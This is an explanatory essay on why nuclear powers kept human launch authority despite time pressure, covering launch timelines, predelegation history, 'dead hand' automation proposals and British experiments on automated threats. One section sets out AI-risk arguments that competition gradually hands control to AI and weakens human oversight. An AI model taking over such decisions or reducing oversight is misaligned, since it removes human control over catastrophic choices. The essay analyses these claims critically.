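# Why nuclear powers kept human launch authority despite pressure for speed

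## How a nuclear launch is decided and why speed matters

Nuclear command and control is the system through which a state decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order to the people who would fire them. It must also stop anyone from firing them without an order. Specialists call its physical side NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. NC3 consists of the sensors, command posts, people and communication links that detect an attack and deliver a launch order. The American NC3 has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects that maintaining and renewing the American NC3 will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

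For the first decade or so of the nuclear age, the weapons were carried by bombers, which take hours to arrive and can turn back. Ballistic missiles are much faster, and nobody can recall them after launch. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, an official history written for the Pentagon, date this change to 1957, when the intercontinental missile appeared. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast needs perhaps half that.

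Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States the president holds it alone and needs nobody's agreement. In Russia the president decides, though the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff appear to prepare the authorisation with him. In Britain only the prime minister can authorise use. In France the president can, with no formal duty to consult anyone first. In China the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, also commands the nuclear forces, and its chairman, Xi Jinping, would probably decide alone. These descriptions come from *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a survey of all nine nuclear-armed states. The American and British descriptions are based on official texts. The Russian one is less certain, and the survey lists the defence minister's exact role among its open questions.

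### From detection to launch

The American procedure is the best known to outsiders. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman (the American silo-based intercontinental missile) who for decades criticized keeping it on high alert, worked out a timetable for a Russian missile attack. The minutes below come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) and are counted from the Russian missile's launch.

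Detecting a missile launch takes about a minute. An infrared satellite picks up the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data at once to warning teams at several command posts.

By minute four, teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, and at Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack is under way. Analysts also ask whether an attack makes sense given what is happening in the world. American practice is to look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. Engineers call this dual phenomenology, and the idea is that a fault in one kind is unlikely to show up in the other at the same moment. But the radars cannot detect the missiles until some time between minutes ten and fifteen.

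If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and hold a telephone or video conference with whichever advisers they can reach. This takes up minutes four to nine. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their likely consequences, mainly civilian deaths in Russia, and to recommend a response. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join may speak if the president asks them, but none has a veto.

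The president decides between minutes ten and seventeen, and can choose from prepared war plans, which an aide carries in a satchel, or wait. Radar confirmation may arrive as late as minute fifteen, so on Blair's figures a president might have only two minutes to decide once both kinds of sensor indicate an attack.

To verify that the order comes from the president, an officer in the Pentagon's command centre issues a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This takes seconds and involves no judgement of whether the order is wise.

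The command centre turns the president's choice into a coded message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and sends it straight to the crews by minute twenty. The message contains the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

At the launch stage, crews compare the message with sealed codes in their own safes, set targets for the missiles and unlock them. Firing a silo missile normally takes four officers turning keys together in two underground capsules. The missiles leave between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines begin firing some minutes later, and bombers release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the start.

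In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object that this account makes a launch look like the natural end of a fixed sequence of steps. They argue that in most crises officials would move back and forth between working out what had happened and working out what to do, perhaps for hours or days, and that the president might well order nothing. That is a fair description of most crises, but the officials who built the system had the worst case in mind. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

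### The time budget

Most of the time pressure comes from missiles in silos, because an attacker knows where the silos are and the owner cannot move the missiles out of the way. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases if warning comes early enough. A government under attack has two choices for its silo missiles. It can launch on warning, which means firing them after sensors detect an incoming attack and before the first warhead lands. Or it can ride out the attack and retaliate with its second-strike force, meaning the weapons that can survive a first strike.

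A third term, launch under attack, is confusing because it has had two meanings. During the Cold War, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it exactly as they defined launch on warning. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, also used it for a launch that waits until the attack is confirmed. Chambers and colleagues describe American policy across several administrations as keeping the option of a prompt launch without relying on it.

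In the early 1960s, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, gave American commanders about fifteen minutes before impact, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records. A 1975 report in the same collection by the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Altitude matters because an attacker could explode warheads above a missile field to hit the missiles as they climbed. Launch on warning would therefore leave about eight minutes to judge whether the radar had seen a real attack, find the president, assemble the advisers, explain the options and choose one. This calculation combines a radar from one decade with a missile estimate from the next, so it gives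 only an order of magnitude.

The seven minutes are open to dispute. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed eleven minutes for crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute the command, and another four for decoding and transmission. On those figures, the radar warning would have left no time to deliberate. Blair, who served in a Minuteman launch capsule in the early 1970s, thought the analysts were wrong and that crews needed three minutes at most. Robert McNamara, as defence secretary, assured a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes was enough to assess the warning, hold the conference, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the early Atlas missiles. The editors at the National Security Archive say fifteen minutes was hardly enough to assess the warning, decide and transmit the order.

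In the early 1970s, satellites began to give nearly 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, because they detect the launch itself, while radar can detect a missile only once it comes into view. Subtracting the same seven minutes leaves about 23, almost three times the earlier allowance. Much of the added time is spent waiting for radar to confirm the satellite data, and the Congressional Research Service reports estimates that a president today would still have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

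A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast cancels the gain. If its flight lasts fifteen minutes, the budget is back to eight minutes, however good the satellites are. Such a missile is also well suited to decapitation, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time.

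### Always and never

A government wants control over its nuclear weapons as well as speed. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and they must never go off by accident or without authorization. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this tension the "always/never" dilemma. As Lewis and Tertrais explain, a state that leans towards "always" tends to accept looser controls, and the balance has varied between states and over time.

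Much of the nuclear command system exists to prevent accidental or unauthorized use. The two-person rule requires at least two people to act together at sensitive points in the chain of command. Electronic locks, which Americans call permissive action links, keep a warhead inert until someone enters a code. As a result, the leader who may order a launch cannot physically carry it out, and the crews who could carry it out have no authority to order it and often lack the codes.

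Each of these safeguards against unauthorized launch also makes a legitimate launch harder. If headquarters is destroyed before it can send the code, a lock that stops a rogue crew will also stop a loyal one. This is a particular problem for submarines, which may be out of contact when the order comes. The United States did not fit its missile submarines with devices requiring a coded order from outside until about 1997. Britain has argued that its submarines do not need such locks because many people on board must act together to launch.

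The dilemma leaves out the case of a president who, misled by a false alarm, orders a launch through the correct channels. The weapons work when ordered and nobody has fired without authority, so neither half of Feaver's rule has failed. A lock or second key would not have helped, because it tests whether an order is genuine. The only protection against a genuine order given in error comes before the order, from accurate warnings and enough time for people to question them.

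### Three ways to save time

A government that thinks eight minutes is too little time can try to deepen its silos, hide its weapons or build better sensors. It also has three ways to shorten the decision itself, and they carry quite different dangers.

One way to launch faster is to decide sooner, on less evidence. Under launch on warning, the leader acts on sensor reports without waiting for an explosion. Pre-emption means striking even earlier, on signs that the enemy is about to attack. Deciding sooner leaves the choice with the same person but makes a mistake more likely. Planners on Eisenhower's National Security Council saw this problem early. Bombers sent off on a false alarm could turn back, but missiles could not, and the planners doubted that American doctrine would allow a missile launch based only on a warning system's report.

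Another option is predelegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as being unable to reach the president. The United States had such arrangements with its senior commanders from 1957 to 1968. Predelegation saves the minutes that officers would spend finding the leader and holding the conference. It also makes a decapitation strike less effective, because commanders would still have the authority to retaliate if the leader were killed. But it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, some of them far removed from the political considerations that a head of government would weigh.

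The last is to authorise a machine to launch automatically once sensor readings meet preset conditions. This saves the most time because it removes both human assessment and deliberation. It also removes the person who might decide that a warning makes no sense, even when the sensor readings are clear.

The usual terms for this last option come from the debate over autonomous weapons. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot act until a person selects the target and authorises the attack, a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. A human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it, but it will otherwise go ahead by itself. A fully automated system has no human in either role. If the person does nothing, because they are asleep, dead or undecided, the missiles stay put when the human is in the loop but launch when the human is on the loop. Launch on warning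 and predelegation both keep a human in the loop, although predelegation may change who that human is.

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades cutting minutes and seconds from the launch process, but they kept a person at the decision itself, where automation would have saved the most time. Satellites report launches automatically, computers predict where the warheads will fall, and the war plans are kept ready in a satchel. The president's deliberation is now the longest single stage in Blair's timetable, taking up to seven of a possible thirty minutes. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had been destroyed, kept officers on duty to give the final order. All five of the states described above have since affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a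 Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

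## The case that rivalry should have handed launch to machines

Several writers on AI risk argue that competition forces rivals to hand decisions to machines, because those who keep people in charge lose to those who don't. If that is true in general, it should apply to nuclear launch, where a leader may have only minutes to decide. Although the theory was developed after the nuclear history, it gives the clearest account of why human launch authority should have disappeared.

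### The selection argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Among rivals, whoever decides and acts faster gains an advantage.
2. Machines decide faster than people.
3. A rival that still relies on people must therefore bring in machines too, or fall behind.
4. Those who fall behind either copy the leader or drop out of the contest.

After enough rounds of competition, the only competitors left are those that have removed humans from the launch decision, even if all of them would have preferred not to. This is usually called selection pressure. Rivalry tends to spread practices that give an advantage, and competitors without them either adopt them or are eliminated.

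Hendrycks (2023) makes the most general version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, so competition among companies and among militaries will produce AI agents that take over human roles. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on the same work and describes strong pressure to give AI more control and reduce human oversight, despite the potential harms.

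*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the clearest military version of the argument. It argues that a firm that refuses to let AI guide its decisions falls behind its competitors, so replacing managers with AI comes to seem inevitable, though nobody set out to give up authority. It then argues that armed forces follow the same path. A modern force without AI would be outmatched, so a government that has come to rely on automated defences cannot remove them without endangering the country. In this account, control passes to AI without a dramatic seizure of power, through a series of small decisions that each look sensible because they save time or money.

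*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. Once machines can compete with people at a task, the paper says, decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement in it. Anyone who accepts this could argue that decades of human launch authority are a poor guide to the future if no machine of the time could have done the job.

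In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes a race among companies and nations in which the only sure winner is AI, because it is faster, smarter and cheaper than people. He argues that governments join the race because they fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. But he doesn't think the outcome is fixed. He wants governments to limit AI, and he cites nuclear technology as one example of something they have managed to limit.

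*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of human disempowerment, objects that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and that in one of them society hands over its decisions without people ever challenging the machines. If people can challenge the machines, selection is a pressure that a government may resist, though doing so would put it at some disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to leave room for this. They think human approval of every minor engagement may matter less than explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks, because they fear a "flash war" in which a small AI error sets off reprisals before anyone can intervene. Nuclear launch is the clearest case of an escalatory attack. But their advice is only a recommendation, and a state under the pressure they describe might not follow it.

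The fourth step also needs adjusting for nuclear weapons. A company that decides too slowly loses customers, and its competitors can see why. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody has seen which launch procedure would lose one. Selection would have to work through planners' fears. The fear of being unable to retaliate could push them towards automation, and so could the fear that nobody will believe their threats.

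### Assured retaliation

A nuclear state benefits from being certain that it can retaliate, and from its enemy knowing this, but gains little from retaliating a few seconds sooner. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, that the United States might need an automated launch system to stay certain that it could retaliate. Both men taught nuclear command and control to American officers, and McGiffin had spent 17 years in the nuclear forces.

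Lowther and McGiffin base their case on shrinking warning time. They divide the response to an attack into three stages: detect, decide and direct. Even after missiles replaced bombers, American officials remained confident they could complete all three in time. Lowther and McGiffin thought new Russian and Chinese weapons might end that confidence. They quote an engineer at RAND as saying that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles are carried up by a ballistic missile, then coast through the atmosphere at nearly 20 times the speed of sound. They can manoeuvre and disguise their target until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by indirect routes to avoid radar, and an attacker could use them to destroy parts of the command system before the main strike.

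If Russian leaders believed they could prevent an American president from ordering retaliation, a surprise attack would look less suicidal to them, and deterrence would weaken before anyone fired.

Lowther and McGiffin's remedy is for the president to decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list, and send the order. They point out that this goes further than the Soviet Perimeter system, because the machine would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

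Automation was the last of four options in the article, so the argument supports it only if the other three are worse. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways, but it would then have to accept many deaths before it responded. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, a policy Lowther and McGiffin call "antithetical to American values". Or it could station missiles close to Russia or China, so that their leaders had equally little time, in the hope that shared danger would bring everyone to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their main concern was not which option the country chose. They also conceded that AI has failed in numerous ways, and that a system for nuclear war could not learn by repetition as a program for the board game Go does.

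Public reaction focused on the fourth option. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. The weapons analyst Luke O'Brien replied more fully in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), where he denied that the new weapons had changed much.

O'Brien noted that on a long flight Avangard, the Russian glide vehicle, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more time. Its unpredictable path hides the point of impact, but the president would still know roughly how many weapons were coming. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines are a real danger, but O'Brien said this had been true for decades and saw little sign that the danger had grown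 since the Cold War. He thought Russia had built these weapons to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had also said. Even a successful surprise attack would miss the American missile submarines already at sea.

O'Brien's other objection, that a launch system might be working from false or missing data, would apply even if warning time had collapsed. Before a crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting starts it will attack the sensors and the communication links. Unlike a Go program, which always has the true position of the stones, a launch system would have to work out whether its data was real. People might do badly at this too, but O'Brien saw no sign that computers would do better. He preferred cheaper ways of keeping leaders alive and in contact, such as mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in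 the air, and letters of last resort, which are instructions for submarine commanders to open if their government has been destroyed.

The six-minute missile is the hardest item for O'Brien's side to dismiss, but it supports a narrower case than the one Lowther and McGiffin made. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers 500 to 600 kilometres in six minutes. Fired from near the coast, it could reach Washington but not the Minuteman silos far inland. It therefore threatens the person who gives the order much more than the missiles that would carry it out. The main benefit of automation against such a weapon is that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Predelegation or a letter in a submarine's safe would give the same benefit and leave the final act to a person.

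Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered the critics a few weeks later. He complained that they expected perfection from AI when people make mistakes through stress, bias and groupthink. He said the United States had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of safeguards, and an AI system would need them too. His other reply was close to the selection argument. American leaders might say they would never automate, but competition with Russia and China could force them to. In his experience, "fear and self-interest trump morality — with few exceptions". On his account, the objections of American strategists matter less because they will give way once a rival automates. His argument also depends on Russia and China wanting to automate, and he offered little support for that beyond the claim that neither government has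 moral qualms that would stop it.

Lowther and McGiffin still stood by their proposal five years after their first article, when they described the system in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after the election, the president would go through a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster than today's equipment and, during an attack, show the president the option closest to the one chosen in calmer conditions. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest of those choices and authorise the launch itself. Wherever the designers used AI, several algorithms of different design would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not.

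They present this as a system that avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president has already made the choices. The president would indeed have chosen which response follows which attack, but in automatic mode the algorithms would judge whether an attack was really happening. If the algorithms all agreed and were all wrong, the missiles would launch without anyone having to act. The manual mode is much easier to defend because it leaves the decision with a human. It would also give the president practice, which Lowther and McGiffin say presidents lack because they do not take part in the regular command exercises.

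Few specialists have joined those who favour giving machines launch authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a launch.

### Giving up the choice

The follow-up article also describes the president switching to automatic mode during a crisis and telling the adversary. The announcement is meant to change what the enemy does before any attack, since it would be pointless if the aim were only to retaliate after a surprise attack. The idea behind it is much older than AI.

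In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling reasoned that a threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. He saw a crisis between nuclear powers as a contest over who would take more risk. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts two of his illustrations. In the first, two climbers are roped together, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump would be hard to believe, since both would die. But the climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger. In the second, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

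Even a small risk of nuclear attack can be enough to make a country give in to a threat. Suppose it would lose *V* by giving in and *L* in an attack, and that resisting raises the chance of an attack by *p*. It does better to give in whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *V*. If an attack would be a hundred times worse than giving in, that means any *p* above one per cent. But *p* may be close to zero as long as a leader who wants to live must give the order, which would weaken the coercer's threat.

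States can make their nuclear threats more credible by issuing them publicly, so that backing down would be embarrassing, by putting forces on high alert, or by delegating authority to junior officers. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that each of these still leaves a person who must choose to launch. A computer would launch even if doing so were irrational, unless someone programmed it not to. An automated system therefore comes closer to an irreversible commitment, although people would still have to build it and switch it on, and might keep a way to override it.

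This gives rivals a reason to automate even if their forces are perfectly safe from attack. But in a game of chicken, once one driver has thrown away the steering wheel, the other gains nothing by doing the same, because then they are certain to collide. The advantage goes to whoever commits first and makes sure the other side knows. So the third step of the selection argument, that rivals must match the leader, holds here only before a crisis, while each side still hopes to commit first.

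### The experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument by asking people on the side being threatened. Their scenario is set in 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine ended. Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Every participant first read that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons.

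Participants then read one of two versions of an explicit threat that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed that line. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning sensors detected the NATO action. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on.

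The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not, and whether Britain should cross the line. Britain was a fairly hard place to find an effect, because it has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to defend Estonia.

The first study, in September 2023, used 800 British citizens, about half of whom read each version of the nuclear threat. Making the threat explicit raised the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35% to 56%, and cut support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%. People who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the risk of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20% against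 10.9%). But automation did not significantly increase their sense of threat from Russia, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already raised all three so much.

The wording of that study favoured the hypothesis because it stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people without that sentence or its counterpart about Putin. Automation still made the threat more credible. Its effect on willingness to cross the line was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant.

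In October 2024 they put the milder wording to 117 members of Parliament. Because there were so few participants, each MP read both versions of the nuclear threat, in random order.

| MPs' average answers | No explicit nuclear threat | Nuclear threat, human decision | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
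| Chance of accidental use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed how credible the MPs found the threat, and the small rise in perceived accident risk was not statistically significant. But it did make them slightly less willing to cross the line. Their willingness was 0.18 points lower on the seven-point scale, a statistically significant difference, and the share who supported crossing was about nine percentage points lower.

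The automated threat worked better without seeming more likely to be carried out, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to be cautious. Or perhaps an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment was not designed to test which is right.

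The accident figures complicate the commitment argument. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might help the coercer by making the target more anxious to back down. But that fear would help only if backing down also got the system switched off, because a country that stays behind the red line still risks an accidental launch. The target's decision should depend on *p*, the extra risk that comes from crossing. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of an attack after crossing by 12.3 points and the perceived chance of an accident without crossing by over 13, so the gap between them did not widen. Among MPs, the gap went from 12.2 points with a human decision to 10.9 with an automated one, a change too small to mean much. If people reasoned strictly by expected losses, automation should have given them no new reason to obey.

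### What the targets' answers leave out

The experiments show that an automated threat can shift opinion in the country it is aimed at, including among politicians. This matters because the first step of the selection argument requires automation to bring some advantage. The advantage looks modest, however. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it that way and notes that large shares of both MPs and the public did not change their views.

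A state deciding whether to automate would also have to weigh the gain against the risk of destroying itself through a malfunction or a hacked sensor. The experiment asked participants to respond as targets of the threat, so it did not test how they would judge that risk as owners of the system. It also did not compare automation with other ways of seeming reckless, such as raising alert levels, which a government can reverse more easily. Finally, an MP's answer to a questionnaire is an imperfect guide to what a cabinet would do if Russian troops were in Estonia.

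The scenario removed another difficulty by having British and American intelligence confirm the order. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine existed and was running, and Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that it would share the computer code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats did work, states would also have a reason to bluff. A successful bluff would bring the benefit without a machine being built, and rivals would have no working system to copy. However, Schwartz and Horowitz think that a reasonable suspicion might be enough to make a target consider backing down.

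They expect most leaders to refuse to automate launch because of the dangers. They think the temptation would be greatest for a government that fears decapitation by a stronger nuclear power, or one that is losing a conventional war and is ready to gamble.

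## The view that human control was already eroded

A government can refuse to automate launch and still lose much of its control over the decision. Bruce Blair argued for decades that this had happened in the United States. In his account, launch authority passed down to generals and admirals because of the need for speed, and the president had only a few minutes to approve a plan that others had written. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command at RAND, described similar delegation in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). If they are right, the nuclear case is weaker evidence against the selection argument than it appears, because rivalry had already removed much of the human control over the decision.

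Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, traced the problem to a command system that could not survive an attack. If Soviet warheads had landed first, he doubted that anyone with the authority to retaliate would have survived to send the order. His own launch capsule in Montana and its four backups were vulnerable to blast. Strategic Air Command kept a command plane, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times with a general on board, but scientists predicted that within minutes the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would leave its pilot unable to steer. Blair thought a few dozen warheads aimed at command posts and communication links could have put American retaliation in serious doubt.

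The United States adapted to this weakness by predelegating launch authority, starting in the mid-1950s, and over the next two decades it also prepared to launch on warning.

### Authority for air defence

At first, nobody could use an American nuclear weapon without the president's explicit permission. That rule ended with nuclear anti-aircraft weapons. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, recommended nuclear warheads as the main weapons of American air defence, along with "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". The panel reasoned that the period after radar detected a bomber would be too short and hectic to get permission and still react, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Planners also feared a mass raid, in which a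 president could hardly have approved each shot. Eisenhower signed the authorisation in April 1956.

The panel expected little harm to people on the ground, because the warheads were small and would explode at high altitude. It estimated that all of them together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon. By 1961 air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

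The authorisation was secret, but General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, described it to a magazine in 1957. He said he did not need to contact Washington before firing at a hostile aircraft, though he would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

Washington could still take the authority back, but the weapons its officers had on hand limited its choices. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the head of NORAD asked whether he could use nuclear weapons against bombers from Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that forces around Florida must use conventional warheads unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. The order worked there because the anti-aircraft missiles on their way to Florida carried only conventional warheads. It would have been hard to carry out elsewhere. The head of NORAD had warned that most of the Army's units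 with these missiles had no conventional warheads. When a general in the Pentagon's war room checked, he learned that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each.

### The orders of 1959

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines that extended advance authority to other kinds of attack. Officials took more than two years to turn them into orders for individual commanders, and Eisenhower tightened the wording during that time. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a meeting in June 1958 at which the president objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that a rapid response might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the orders, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

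The orders went to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. Parts of one survive in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a State Department publication. A commander could act only when there was clearly no time for the president, or whoever had taken over his powers, to decide. The commander's authority ended once he could reach either of them, and he had to make sure he was not acting on an accident or false information. The president kept the decision to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States unless communications had failed. Even then, the order required authenticated evidence of the attack.

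A draft of the 1957 guidelines, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks. Commanders were to use no more weapons than necessary, hit only military targets and report to the president immediately.

The orders' one large loophole was that they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself.

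Kennedy inherited these orders and left them in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. His aide McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a "thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative", according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues that predelegation was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the orders, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

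That September, after his election opponent Barry Goldwater had publicly discussed delegation, Johnson said in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy warned him that this was inaccurate, but Johnson did not correct it. The next day Bundy summarised what the orders allowed in a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted use |
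|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, on the same condition | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the commander's own forces | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

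Commanders had the most freedom where an attack might involve many aircraft or where a missile was about to leave a submarine. This fits the selection argument, since commanders received authority first where time was shortest. But Eisenhower also gave authority away most freely where a mistake would kill the fewest civilians. Bundy noted that Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons much less serious when they would hit only military forces. A Soviet missile attack on the United States would also have left very little time, yet in that case commanders had orders to make every effort to reach the president.

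### From Johnson to Clinton

The orders for retaliation left a general less to decide than the word "authority" suggests. By 1968 the orders, then code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They applied even if the attack was accidental or conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). A general who followed them would have been carrying out a fixed rule, much as a machine would.

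In October 1968 Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, recommended changing commanders' instructions for using nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* record his proposals to Johnson. Commanders would be able to limit a nuclear response and direct it at one country, and they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day. Commanders gained more discretion over how to respond to a nuclear attack but lost the power to use nuclear weapons first.

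The declassified orders end there, but predelegation apparently continued. According to Blair, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority, and the senior commanders passed it on to admirals and generals of about two-star rank, including the general aboard Looking Glass. Eisenhower had not wanted his commanders to pass authority down without specific presidential approval. One of Blair's former superiors, who became deputy head of Strategic Air Command under Reagan, said after retiring that he could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack on his own discretion, though this claim rests on a private conversation with Blair.

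Blair reports that Bill Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, quietly withdrew predelegation in about 1993. Senior generals told him this, and Perry confirmed it. The timing is less certain than his account suggests, because the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quotes unnamed sources as saying in 1998 that some elements of it still existed. The White House would not comment. In 2012 Burr wrote that the public record still did not show whether predelegation survived in some form.

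Even after authority was withdrawn, the military kept the codes that make a launch order valid and unlock the weapons. It has always held these codes, and Blair says Clinton and Perry left them spread among the command posts. During the Cold War, a crew receiving a correctly coded message could not tell whether the president had approved it. So even at its strictest, presidential control depends on officers obeying the rule to wait for the president.

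### The path to launch on warning

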